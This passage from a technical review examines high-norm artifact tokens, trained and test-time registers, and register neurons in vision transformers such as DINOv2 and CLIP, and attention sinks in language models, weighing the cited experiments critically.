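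High-norm tokens could easily disrupt this procedure. They lie in the background but no longer resemble their neighbours, so one of them may have very few similar patches and become the seed. The box would then surround background, such as sky, instead of an object.

| Model | VOC 2007, without / with registers | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 11.7 / 27.1 | 13.1 / 32.7 | 10.7 / 25.1 |
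| OpenCLIP | 38.8 / 37.1 | 44.3 / 42.0 | 31.0 / 27.9 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 / 55.4 | 40.2 / 60.0 | 26.9 / 42.0 |

On VOC 2007, training DINOv2 with registers closed about three quarters of the gap between its score and the 61.9 that Siméoni and colleagues had reached with the original DINO. Darcet and colleagues manually added a bias to the similarities because features from different models are scaled differently, so the scores depend partly on the bias they chose.

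OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers on all three datasets, even though the registers removed its high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues explain that there was little to gain because they had given LOST OpenCLIP's value vectors instead of its keys. Maps computed from the keys and queries showed artifacts, but maps computed from the values were clean even without registers. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the outliers lie in the null space of the value projection, so the value matrix maps whatever is unusual about these tokens to zero. Attention could then not pass it on to other tokens. This would fit a no-op sink if the rest of the value vector were small too, but a smooth map doesn't show that it is. Nor can value vectors be free of artifacts in every model, because Darcet and colleagues also used values for DeiT III, and there registers more than doubled the score.

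Registers fix only some of the problems with background patches. In Shi and colleagues' test for background bias, registers lowered the score from 42.7% to 41.5% for a label-trained model and from 39.8% to 37.6% for OpenCLIP, although the high norms were gone. LOST compares patches with each other, while this test compares them with [CLS]. A model can therefore improve on LOST but not on this test, because its patches may become consistent with each other while background patches still contain information about the object.

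### Adding registers to a finished model

Few groups can afford to retrain a large model to get cleaner features. In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper method, PH-Reg. It needs only unlabelled images, and they ran it on four GPUs. The method starts with two copies of the trained model, a frozen teacher and a student with 16 new registers.

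The teacher processes ten versions of each image: the original and nine copies that are randomly shifted by up to 15% of its width and height and sometimes mirrored. PH-Reg moves the resulting features back to their original places and averages them. Artifacts don't move with the image content, so after realignment they land in different places and the average dilutes them. The student receives only the original image and learns to reproduce the averaged features. Training updates only the student's registers, patch embedding, position embeddings and last layer.

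On ADE20k, a linear probe on the features improved from 35.8 to 38.1 for OpenAI's CLIP, from 37.7 to 39.3 for OpenCLIP and from 47.8 to 48.7 for DINOv2-B. The registers may not account for all of this improvement, because the teacher's averaging improves the target whether or not the student has registers. For the CLIP-type models, the teacher also had a modified last attention layer that favours nearby patches, and that modification alone raised CLIP's score to 37.1.

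An ablation gives better evidence that the registers themselves help. When Chen and colleagues trained only the registers, adding a single one brought even the worst-matched 1% of features closer to the target than the median feature of the unmodified model. Adding more than four brought little further improvement. Darcet and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch, had also found that the first register produced most of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues later showed that an extra token can take over the high norms without any training.

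Chen and colleagues also report that artifact patches, usually described as high-norm, generally had lower norms than their surroundings in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP, though they had higher norms in DINOv2 and one CLIP variant. Darcet and colleagues, however, found high-norm patches in OpenCLIP. The two groups may disagree because they measured norms in different places. For their CLIP students, Chen and colleagues use the value output of the last layer instead of its normal output. If they measured norms there too, a token with a long residual vector and a short value vector, as expected of a no-op sink, would look like a low-norm artifact. Measuring both the residual and value norms of the same patches would settle whether this explains the disagreement.

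### Where the high norms went

Darcet and colleagues compared token norms in DINOv2 with and without registers. With registers, no patch had an unusually high norm, but some of the registers did. The registers' norms also clustered around a few distinct values, unlike those of the outlier patches in the model without registers. Darcet and colleagues don't explain this difference. It may arise because each register starts from the same vector in every image and so ends up near its own typical norm, while the outliers started from many different patches.

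The global information also moved from the outlier patches to the register. On the Aircraft dataset, where the difference between normal and high-norm tokens had been especially large, a classifier identified the aircraft model with 73.3% accuracy from an outlier patch in a vision transformer trained without registers. In one trained with a single register, it reached 71.1% from the register. Accuracy hardly changed for normal patches (15.5% without registers and 14.5% with one) or for [CLS] (84.6% and 85.2%).

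The remaining patches kept about the same local information. Without registers, probes predicted the position of normal patches with 66.3% accuracy and reconstructed their pixels with an error of 15.9. With four registers, the figures were 65.8% and 16.0. Registers therefore seem to restore the small share of patches that the model had been overwriting, rather than improve features across the whole image. That would explain why segmentation improved only modestly while LOST, which can fail because of a single bad seed, gained 20 points.

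### Do clean attention maps show what the model uses?

Since the computation has only moved, a clean attention map may give a false picture of how the model arrives at its output. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, make this objection. People read the attention from [CLS] to the patches as a map of where the global summary comes from. With registers, the attention output for [CLS] has two parts:

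$$o_{\mathrm{cls}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

The map shows only the weights $a_i$ in the first sum. If the second sum dominates, the map can look sensible and still leave out most of what determined the output.

Lappe and Giese tested the four released DINOv2 models with registers, which range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the last layer, [CLS] attended mainly to patches in the small and base models and shifted towards registers in the large and giant ones. The giant model varied greatly between images, relying mostly on patches for some and almost ignoring them for others.

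Attention weights alone don't prove influence, because the registers could have short value vectors or repeat what the patches already provide. Lappe and Giese therefore recomputed the [CLS] output of the last attention layer from patches alone and from registers alone, and compared each version with the full output by linear centred kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

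Each row of $X$ or $Y$ is the output for one image, minus the average over all images. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity of every pair of images, and CKA is 1 when both versions arrange the images in the same way. In the two smaller models, the patch-only output agreed almost perfectly with the full output. This agreement broke down as model size increased, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the full output more closely than the patch-only output did. For one example image, the giant model's patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two were nearly orthogonal. Lappe and Giese say that the split is not this extreme for every image.

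They also trained a classifier on the full output, using one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on the partial outputs. For the two larger models, it did poorly on the patch-only outputs. They conclude that the models don't extract class information from the patch features, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. A classifier trained on the full output can fail on a partial one because the missing part shifts every vector, even if the class information is still there. Training a classifier on patch-only outputs would be a fairer test. CKA doesn't have this weakness, since subtracting the average removes any constant shift.

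These tests are also limited to the last layer. All the image information in a register came from the patches in earlier layers, so the patches do contribute, but before the layer people usually use to draw the map. Size may also not be the only difference between the models. The smaller DINOv2 models are distilled from the giant one, and if the versions with registers are too, the training method could account for part of the trend.

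Registers are not the sole cause of the decoupling. In the giant model without registers, Lappe and Giese found that the last layer mostly preserved what [CLS] already contained and that the patches added only small corrections, so they regard [CLS] itself as a kind of register. They recommend building models without registers or a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, and penalizing outlier patches during training. They acknowledge that it is untested whether such a model would classify images as well. With existing models, the objection is a good reason not to treat a clean map from a large DINOv2 model as an explanation of its output. It doesn't count against using registers for segmentation or object discovery, which depend on the patch features themselves.

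### Does the content of a register matter?

Lappe and Giese also found that, in the next-to-last layer of the giant model, the register with the highest norm was almost the same vector in every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. A few outlier channels produce nearly all of this similarity. They found that the layer normalisation before the last attention step shrinks these channels, so that attention can use the smaller ones that vary with the image. Dividing a vector by its spread does not change the proportions between its coordinates, so the learned scale for each channel must cause much of the shrinking relative to the others.

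The network can use these smaller channels, but it may not do so. Parodi and Segado (2026), in *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, tested this on small models by altering the registers at the last layer. Setting them to zero cut the classification accuracy of a DINOv3 model from 62.0% to 25.4% and that of a DINOv2 model by 18.9 points, while zeroing four random patches had a negligible effect. But replacing each register with its average over 5,000 images changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in either model. Parodi and Segado conclude that registers act as a scaffold for attention and that their image-specific content is irrelevant.

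This is convincing for classification at the last layer of these small models. It may not hold for the giant model, where the register-only output reproduced much of how the full output arranges different images. Registers that are identical for every image could produce some of that variation, because the attention they receive differs between images, but probably not all of it. Repeating the averaging test on the giant model would show how much of the variation depends on the registers' content.

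Darcet and colleagues found no distinct high-norm patches in DINOv2 at sizes S and B, so registers had nothing to replace there, yet the small model trained with registers came to depend on them. Heavy use of a register therefore doesn't prove that the model needed one. The large models trained without registers are better evidence of a need, because they gave up image patches for the same purpose. Retraining with registers shows that these large models need tokens for some computation, and that the tokens don't have to be image patches, but it doesn't show what the computation is.

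## Which neurons create high-norm tokens, and can registers be added without training?

Retraining a model with registers replaces every weight, so it cannot show which parts of the original network produced the high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues studied already trained models and traced the high norms to a small set of MLP neurons, which they call register neurons. By editing only these neurons' activations, they could move the high norms to any patch they chose or to an extra token outside the image. Adding the extra token gave the model something close to a trained register without retraining.

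### From a jump in norm to a few neurons

Jiang and colleagues measured the largest patch norm after every attention and MLP step on 1,000 ImageNet images to find the step where it jumps. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6, and in DINOv2-L at the MLP of layer 17. In both models, the strongest attention from [CLS] to any patch rose soon afterwards.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. In OpenCLIP, 10 of about 37,000 neurons had extreme activations at the outlier's position in the layers before the outlier formed. For DINOv2-L, they found the highest-norm patch in each image and averaged the activations of the layer-17 neurons there. Fewer than 25 of the layer's 4,096 neurons had activations far above the rest. The same neurons were highly active at the outlier in image after image. This is better evidence than the skewed distribution, which proves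 little by itself because ordinary patches also have a few very active neurons. For the three DINOv2 neurons they plotted, the activation map almost perfectly matched the map of patch norms.

In OpenCLIP, the location of a high-norm token is set before its norm grows. Some neurons in the layers before layer 6 are already most active at the patches that will later have high norms, and changing the activations of neurons in layer 5 or earlier also changes the activations in layer 6. Where the layer 6 neurons activate therefore depends partly on earlier neurons.

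The output weights of these neurons help explain how so few of them can have such a large effect. Jiang and colleagues compared the vectors that four register neurons in layer 5 of OpenCLIP add to the residual stream with those of random neurons in the same layer. The register neurons shared unusually large weights in certain coordinates, such as 408 and 579, and the random ones did not. Vectors that point in similar directions add up to a longer vector. If ten neurons each add a vector of length 20, the sum has length 200 when all ten point in the same direction, but only $20\sqrt{10}$, or about 63, when they are at right angles to each other. The shared coordinates also account for the massive activations in these tokens, since most of the added length goes into those few coordinates.

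### How to find register neurons automatically

Jiang and colleagues turned this analysis into a search that needs only a small set of unlabelled images:

1. Choose the layer at which outliers appear, and run the model on the images.
2. Mark every patch whose norm after that layer exceeds a threshold.
3. For every neuron in the layers up to and including the chosen one, average its activation over the marked patches.
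4. Keep the neurons with the highest averages.

For DINOv2-L, they chose layer 17, a threshold of 150 and the top 45 neurons. This is more than the about 25 neurons that stood out in layer 17 because the search also covers all earlier layers. For a larger CLIP model with about 100,000 neurons, they kept 100.

Someone has to choose all three settings for each model, usually after plotting its norms. In a model such as DeiT3-S, which has no gap in its norms, any threshold would be arbitrary. The search also ranks neurons by how active they are at outliers, without subtracting how active they are elsewhere, so a neuron that is highly active on every patch could make the list even if it had nothing to do with outliers. The search only finds candidates, and the evidence that they create high norms comes from editing them.

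### Moving the high norm

The edit takes place during the forward pass, while the model processes an image. Let $a_n(t)$ be the activation of register neuron $n$ at token $t$, and let $s$ be the token that should receive the high norm. For every register neuron, the edit sets

$$a'_n(s) = \max_t a_n(t), \qquad a'_n(t) = 0 \ \text{ for all } t \neq s$$

The edit doesn't change the weights, and it affects the activations of other neurons only through later layers. If an image had several outliers, the edit gathers them in one place.

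When Jiang and colleagues chose a random patch as $s$, that patch took on the high norm and received the strong attention from [CLS], while the largest norm among the other patches fell. This worked in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They could also arrange the bright spots of DINOv2's attention map into shapes of their choice. The chosen patches did not have to be background or resemble their neighbours. Redundancy therefore affects where high norms normally appear, but a patch can hold a high norm without it.

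Two controls on OpenCLIP rule out simpler explanations. Jiang and colleagues first picked the same number of random neurons in each layer and edited them in the same way, but the chosen patch did not gain a high norm. They then gave the random neurons the high activations of the register neurons, and the patch's norm still stayed low. A high activation therefore produces a high norm only in a neuron whose output vector points in the right direction, which fits the large weights that the register neurons' output vectors share.

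To make a test-time register, they added a token initialized to zeros, sent it through the network with the others, and used it as $s$. The norms and attention then moved to the extra token much as they had moved to a chosen patch. In DINOv2-L, the original model's attention maps have artifacts in plain areas around layer 18, but those maps were clean with the extra token.

Zeroing the neurons at all other tokens also removes any ordinary work they do there. Jiang and colleagues' released code includes gentler options, such as changing only the outlier activations or replacing the others with their average. The main experiments used zeroing, and the results below suggest that it does the model little harm.

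### How close is it to a trained register?

The table compares the original models with versions that have one test-time register. For DINOv2-L, it also includes the official model trained with registers. The first five rows report results on tests that Darcet and colleagues used for trained registers, and the last row shows how well the [CLS] attention map separates the main object from its background.

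| Test | DINOv2-L: original / trained registers / test-time register | OpenCLIP: original / test-time register |
|---|---|---|
| LOST, VOC 2007 | 32.2 / 56.2 / 53.8 | 30.8 / 30.9 |
| LOST, VOC 2012 | 36.8 / 60.2 / 57.9 | 35.9 / 35.9 |
| LOST, COCO | 25.4 / 42.3 / 41.9 | 23.4 / 23.6 |
| ADE20k mIoU | 48.2 / 49.1 / 49.1 | 40.2 / 40.3 |
| NYUd depth error (× 100) | 38.7 / 38.2 / 37.8 | 60.3 / 59.5 |
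| Attention-map mIoU | 38.3 / 33.9 / 38.9 | 34.7 / 40.0 |

On VOC 2007, the test-time register closes 90% of the gap between the original DINOv2 and the version with trained registers. This is better evidence about the cause of the gap than retraining could give, because two separately trained models differ in all their weights, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss small differences in classification accuracy. The test-time register leaves the weights unchanged, so the gain of 21.6 points must come from the edit. This result supports the idea that a few outlier patches were degrading LOST's results and that the rest of the features were already good enough.

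For each model, they report the best LOST score across keys, queries and values from the last four layers, with a bias adjusted by hand. Choosing the setting by its score inflates every figure somewhat, but could hardly explain a difference of over 20 points. OpenCLIP gains almost nothing, as it did with trained registers, probably because its value vectors already gave clean maps.

The improvements in segmentation and depth are small, as they were with trained registers. Without further training, OpenCLIP classifies images from text descriptions no worse than before. This is a stricter test than a linear probe, because a probe trained on the edited features can learn to compensate for small shifts, while the text descriptions stay the same.

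Attention maps that look cleaner don't always match the object's outline better on both mIoU and pixel accuracy, the share of correctly labelled pixels. Jiang and colleagues averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention over all heads, split the map into foreground and background, and compared it with human annotations for 4,276 ImageNet images. Adding registers without training raised OpenCLIP's mIoU by 5.3 points but lowered its pixel accuracy from 76.0% to 74.2%. In DINOv2, mIoU rose by only 0.6 points and pixel accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The model with trained registers had the lowest mIoU but the highest pixel accuracy, 91.4%.

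They also tested a vision-language model, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, in which a CLIP image encoder supplies patch tokens to a language model. Adding a test-time register to the encoder left the average score on eight benchmarks at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. They did not pass the register on to the language model, so it received only ordinary patches, without the high-norm tokens. Scores should have fallen if the outlier patches had been storing something about the image that the language model needed and could not find elsewhere.

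### Does a patch lose its content when it gets a high norm?

The probes discussed earlier did not establish whether high-norm tokens lose information about their own patch or only encode it differently. Jiang and colleagues could now give a high norm to a patch with known, important content and check whether the model still used that content.

They did this with typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object misleads the model. CLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as a cat if the dog has a label reading "cat" on it. Their test set, RTA-100, has about 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 classes with misleading text on them. They located the largest area of text in each photograph with text-recognition software, then used the register neurons in OpenAI's CLIP to move the high norms onto the patches in that area.

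The attacks succeeded on 50.5% of the original images and on 7.5% after the edit. Painting over the text with the area's average colour instead reduced the success rate to 7.6%. The edit changed about 0.02% of the model's neurons, while the painting covered about 10% of the image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the content of an outlier patch disappears from the computation and doesn't move elsewhere.

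This is the best evidence so far that a high norm causes the loss of local content. A simple explanation is that normalisation shrinks a token's small coordinates when a few others are huge. The success rate shows only that too little of the text remains to change CLIP's choice between the true label and the written one. A probe could still find traces of the word.

The experiment gives another reason to be careful with attention maps. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, strong attention moves to whichever patch receives the high norm. If the same happens in OpenAI's CLIP, the text would be one of the brightest areas of the map even though the model no longer reads it.

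### What one register can and cannot replace

A test-time register starts from zeros, so any information it contains about an image must have reached it through the network. A linear probe on the test-time register of DINOv2-L classified ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy, the same as for the original outlier patches. Starting the token from random values gave 84.6%, and starting it from the average patch gave 84.5%. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026), which uses these tokens to generate images, takes such scores as a sign that test-time registers encode systematic information rather than just noise. The scores don't show that the model itself uses this information.

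To see how much extra registers matter, Jiang and colleagues separated the part of the attention output that comes from registers from the part that comes from all other tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \in \text{registers}} A_{ti} v_i + \sum_{i \notin \text{registers}} A_{ti} v_i$$

They computed the first sum in the last attention layer of DINOv2-L, with one test-time register and then with up to five that shared the register neurons. The update from five registers had a cosine similarity of 0.985 to the update from one. One extra token is therefore enough for the outliers that this model makes by itself.

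They then tested whether a single token could replace the four trained registers in DINOv2-L. They built a synthetic register by taking, for each coordinate, the value with the largest magnitude among the four. Its update had an average cosine similarity of 0.834 to the update from all four. Since this procedure keeps every register's massive activations and discards most of the smaller values, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the main role of trained registers may be to hold large activations. They add that the registers may also do something else, because the similarity is below 1.

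Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.834 still differ considerably. They are about 33 degrees apart, and around 30% of the squared length of one is at right angles to the other ($1 - 0.834^2 \approx 0.30$). This perpendicular part could be image information, or different constant vectors that the four registers supply to different heads. It could also be an effect of the construction, because no real register ever had this combination of values. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it can't show how much the register update matters to the tokens that receive it. Even so, the difference suggests that a trained model splits some functions among its registers that a test-time register doesn't perform. This may be related to Darcet and colleagues' finding that ImageNet accuracy kept rising with more registers after the first had removed the artifacts.

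### Removing the neurons, and repairing the damage with a constant

The simplest way to stop outliers from spoiling attention maps would be to switch off the neurons that create them, but in OpenCLIP-B this reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. Moving the same activations to an extra token doesn't reduce accuracy. The model therefore needs some token with these activations, but that token doesn't have to be an image patch.

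One possible explanation is that attention heads need a token to absorb their surplus attention. Without the high activations, the sink's logit might fall to the level of the others, and a head that had added almost nothing would instead add an average of ordinary value vectors. These additions, from every head that had relied on the sink, could disrupt later layers. Another is that later layers depend on a useful vector that the sink supplied.

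Both explanations allow the missing part to be the same for every image. If the model was instead using the outlier to store information about the particular image, a constant replacement should fail. Jiang and colleagues tested this with attention biases. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* had proposed training a model with an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$ in each head, so that the head computes

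$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens. The extra pair works like one more token that every token can attend to, but it is not part of the residual stream and never changes.

Jiang and colleagues created such biases without training. They ran OpenCLIP-B with a test-time register on 1,000 images and set $k'$ and $v'$ to the register's average key and value in each head. Then they removed the register, set the register neurons to zero and ran the model with the biases. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. No high-norm tokens remained in any layer, and the attention maps were about as clean as with a test-time register.

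This result goes further than the test-time register because the biases are the same for every image, and only the attention they receive can vary. Zero-shot classification in OpenCLIP-B therefore does not need whatever image information the high-norm tokens contain. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal that the model creates these tokens mainly to store global information and retrieve it later. The information that probes find in them is more likely a by-product, at least for this task and model.

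The same conclusion may not hold for DINOv2. Its high-norm tokens are more informative about the image than those of OpenCLIP-B, and Jiang and colleagues call the bias method preliminary and tested it only on OpenCLIP-B. Tasks that need more detail than a class name could also depend on image information that classification doesn't need. The bias restores two constant functions, the place for surplus attention and the average value vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads need both. Running the model with $v'$ set to zero would test this. If accuracy stayed at 71.3%, the heads would need only the place for surplus attention.

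The loss from zeroing a token is also a poor measure of how much the model relies on the token's content. The later layers never encountered a zero vector in training, so part of the loss can come from the unfamiliar input. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced trained registers with averages, noise, and registers from other images, and concluded that zeroing exaggerates the role of their content. The repair with attention biases leads to the same conclusion in a model that never had trained registers.

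Jiang and colleagues suggest that the method could also be useful in language models, though they did not test it there. They report that massive activations are smaller in vision transformers, mostly below 500, than in language models, where they can reach 10,000 times the average activation. Values this large are a problem for quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, because a single one forces a coarse scale on all the others.

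### Why would a network have such neurons?

The published version of the paper also includes what Jiang and colleagues call a simple mathematical model of register neurons and high-norm tokens. According to an online explainer of their work, the model's main proposition concerns a neuron with input direction $u_1$ and output direction $u_2$. If the task head, the final map from features to predictions, sends both directions to zero, the network can use the neuron to create an attention sink without changing its prediction.

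A short calculation shows how this could work. Call the task head $W$, and suppose that the neuron changes a token $h$ to

$$h' = h + \phi(u_1^\top h)\,u_2$$

where $\phi$ is the MLP's nonlinear function. Because $Wu_2 = 0$, we get $Wh' = Wh$, however strongly the neuron is activated. Attention reads the token through a different matrix, $W_K$, which produces the keys. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit between this token and a query $q$ changes by

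$$\frac{\phi(u_1^\top h)\; q^\top W_K u_2}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

This can be large as long as $W_K$ doesn't also map $u_2$ to zero, so the neuron can mark a token for attention in a direction that the task head ignores. With normalisation, the logit stays bounded, because a very long vector only brings the input to attention closer to the direction of $u_2$. The condition on $u_1$ plausibly means that the neuron selects its token by a feature irrelevant to the task, which would fit the preference for plain background.

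The model is compatible with the large loss from zeroing the neurons, because the proposition concerns what the task head reads directly from the token. The loss in OpenCLIP appears to come through attention instead, where other tokens had relied on the sink. The proposition shows that a network can tolerate such neurons, but it doesn't explain why they form. The explainer points to the softmax constraint, which is a plausible reason. None of these experiments tests it, because all of them edit a network after training, when the neurons and the heads that depend on them already exist.

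The evidence that register neurons determine where high-norm tokens appear is much stronger. In CLIP-type models and DINOv2, moving these neurons' activations to other tokens moves the high norms too, and removing the activations removes the high norms. Editing random neurons has neither effect. Jiang and colleagues say that they examined only neurons and that other components, such as attention layers and position encodings, may contribute. These components could supply the signal that activates the first register neurons in the chain. They could also produce high norms without any neuron, as SigLIP's position embedding does at one cell of its grid. The edits also don't show what the first neurons respond to. Jiang and colleagues describe the role of register neurons as independent of the image, which is reasonable for their effect on a token. But where they activate depends partly on the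 image, since high norms tend to appear at patches that resemble their neighbours.

The lazy aggregation that Shi and colleagues describe could explain why training leads global information to collect in the background. It doesn't explain why a few neurons would make the vectors of some background patches ten times as long as the others, and the attention-bias result suggests that OpenCLIP needs the long vectors for something other than the global information. The two accounts may describe separate problems. If so, adding a test-time register should leave Shi and colleagues' measure of background bias almost unchanged, as trained registers did.

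Tracking register neurons during training would help explain their origin. High-norm tokens appear in DINOv2 only after about a third of training, so checkpoints from before and after that point could show what changes first. If attention heads began to attend more to some plain patches before the neurons developed large output weights, the need for a sink probably came first and the neurons became a way to meet it. If the output weights grew first, the heads may have adapted to tokens that arose for another reason.

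## Why do language models form attention sinks?

Language models depend on their first few tokens, just as OpenCLIP depends on having some token with very high activations. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) discovered this while trying to make language models process endless text, and introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

### What breaks when the first tokens are removed

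A language model writes one token at a time and stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. The obvious way to limit this is to store only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, storing up to 1,024 tokens at a time. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step.

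Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so having tokens in those positions matters much more than what the tokens are. The effect of removing the first tokens varied widely between models. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B.

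In all but the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, attention goes mainly to the first token. Removing that token takes the largest term out of the softmax denominator. In the earlier example with logits of 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, each of the other four tokens would rise from 0.25% of the attention to 25%, so the head could no longer keep its contribution close to zero.

Xiao and colleagues also trained three models with 160 million parameters to see whether a dedicated sink would help. One was a standard model. Another had a learned token at the start of every training text, which makes it much like a register with a fixed place. The third used a modified softmax:

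$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The extra 1 in the modified softmax has the same effect as a token whose key and value are both zero. The model with the learned token reached a perplexity of 18.01 when it kept only that token and the latest 1,023, and keeping more initial tokens did not improve this. The standard model scored 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two. The model with the modified softmax scored 19.90 with one initial token and needed four to reach 18.01, so its heads were still using ordinary tokens as sinks.

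The zero key may explain why the modified softmax helped so little. Its logit is always 0, so a head with 1,024 other tokens would have to push all their logits down to about −11.5 to put 99% of its attention on the zero key. A learned token can have a key that matches the queries, so a head can attend to it much more easily. The model also comes to depend on the learned token. Removing it raised perplexity to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the standard model without its first tokens.

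### Heads with nothing to add

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to softmax, which requires attention weights to sum to one. They argue that the first token becomes a sink because the causal mask lets every later token see it.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that fits this explanation well. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the start token, a marker at the beginning of every text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

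One head can only illustrate the explanation. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested it by training many versions of a small Llama-style model, with about 60 million parameters, and changing how attention works. They measured how many heads have a sink on the first token:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_1 = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i1} > 0.3\right]$$

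The model has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, and the texts have $T = 64$ tokens. The bracket equals 1 if a head gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. The table shows the share of heads above this threshold for several kinds of attention, along with the share that used an added attention bias as their sink.

| Attention | Sink on first token | Sink on the bias | Validation loss |
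|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.18% | – | 3.73 |
| Bias with learned key, zero value | 0.00% | 73.34% | 3.72 |
| Bias with learned key and value | 0.04% | 72.76% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | 17.53% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, normalised | 30.24% | – | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not normalised | 0.44% | – | 3.70 |

A bias with a zero value, which can only absorb attention, completely replaced the sink on the first token. Letting the model learn the value as well didn't lower the loss, so there is no sign that these heads needed a constant update. When Gu and colleagues fixed the value at a vector of length 20, only 1.51% of heads used the bias, and the sink returned to the first token in 25.88% of heads. These results are good evidence that sinks in these models are no-op sinks.

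The sigmoid rows show the effect of removing softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to 1. A sigmoid maps each logit separately to a weight between 0 and 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sinks almost disappeared with sigmoid attention and came back when Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum. In models with 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid without normalisation reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The sigmoid model also had no massive activations.

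### Keeping tokens distinct

In Llama 3.1 405B, about 78% of heads give the first token more than 80% of their attention. Barbero and colleagues argue that these heads, by adding little to the other tokens' vectors, protect the network from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging by attention makes the vectors too similar.

Let $V$ be the matrix of all $n$ token vectors. Their distance from the average vector is

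$$\left\lVert V - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top V \right\rVert_F$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. In a network with only attention layers and no residual connections, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers have residual connections and MLPs, which complicate the analysis, so Barbero and colleagues also derived a limit on how strongly a change in token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

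$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \leq C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The sum covers every route from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. Each $\bar a$ is the attention between two tokens, summed over heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the two tokens are the same. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If the first token receives nearly all the attention, routes through other tokens get small weights. Under a causal mask, the first token can't carry the change because it never attends to token $i$.

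The right side is an upper bound on the effect, so a large value there doesn't prove that the effect is large. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing the input would normally change them.

This limit led Barbero and colleagues to expect more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the texts. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more, while validation losses were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with strong sinks rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers) to 73% at 70 billion (80 layers) and 78% at 405 billion (126 layers).

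Gu and colleagues found a weaker relation with size. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, had sinks, and Pythia was the only one of the five model families they compared that had clearly more sinks in larger models. Part of this disagreement may come from the threshold for counting a head as having a sink. Gu and colleagues used 30%, while Barbero and colleagues used 80% for Llama. At 30%, 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B count as having a sink, which leaves little room for an increase. But over-mixing in deep networks can hardly be the main reason for sinks in a model as small as Pythia-14M. The effect of text length also fits the softmax explanation, since longer texts contain more tokens that are irrelevant to a head.

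The most direct test of over-mixing used Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start token. However, removing the token may also have damaged the model in other ways, which could have made it more sensitive to the changed word. In models they trained with a start token always first, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Comparing models trained with and without sinks would avoid this problem.

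The two explanations are compatible. Barbero and colleagues agree that sinks let heads do almost nothing, and add a reason why this could benefit the whole network. The results from sigmoid models are consistent with both explanations, because a head that can give every token a weight near zero can avoid both unwanted updates and unwanted mixing.

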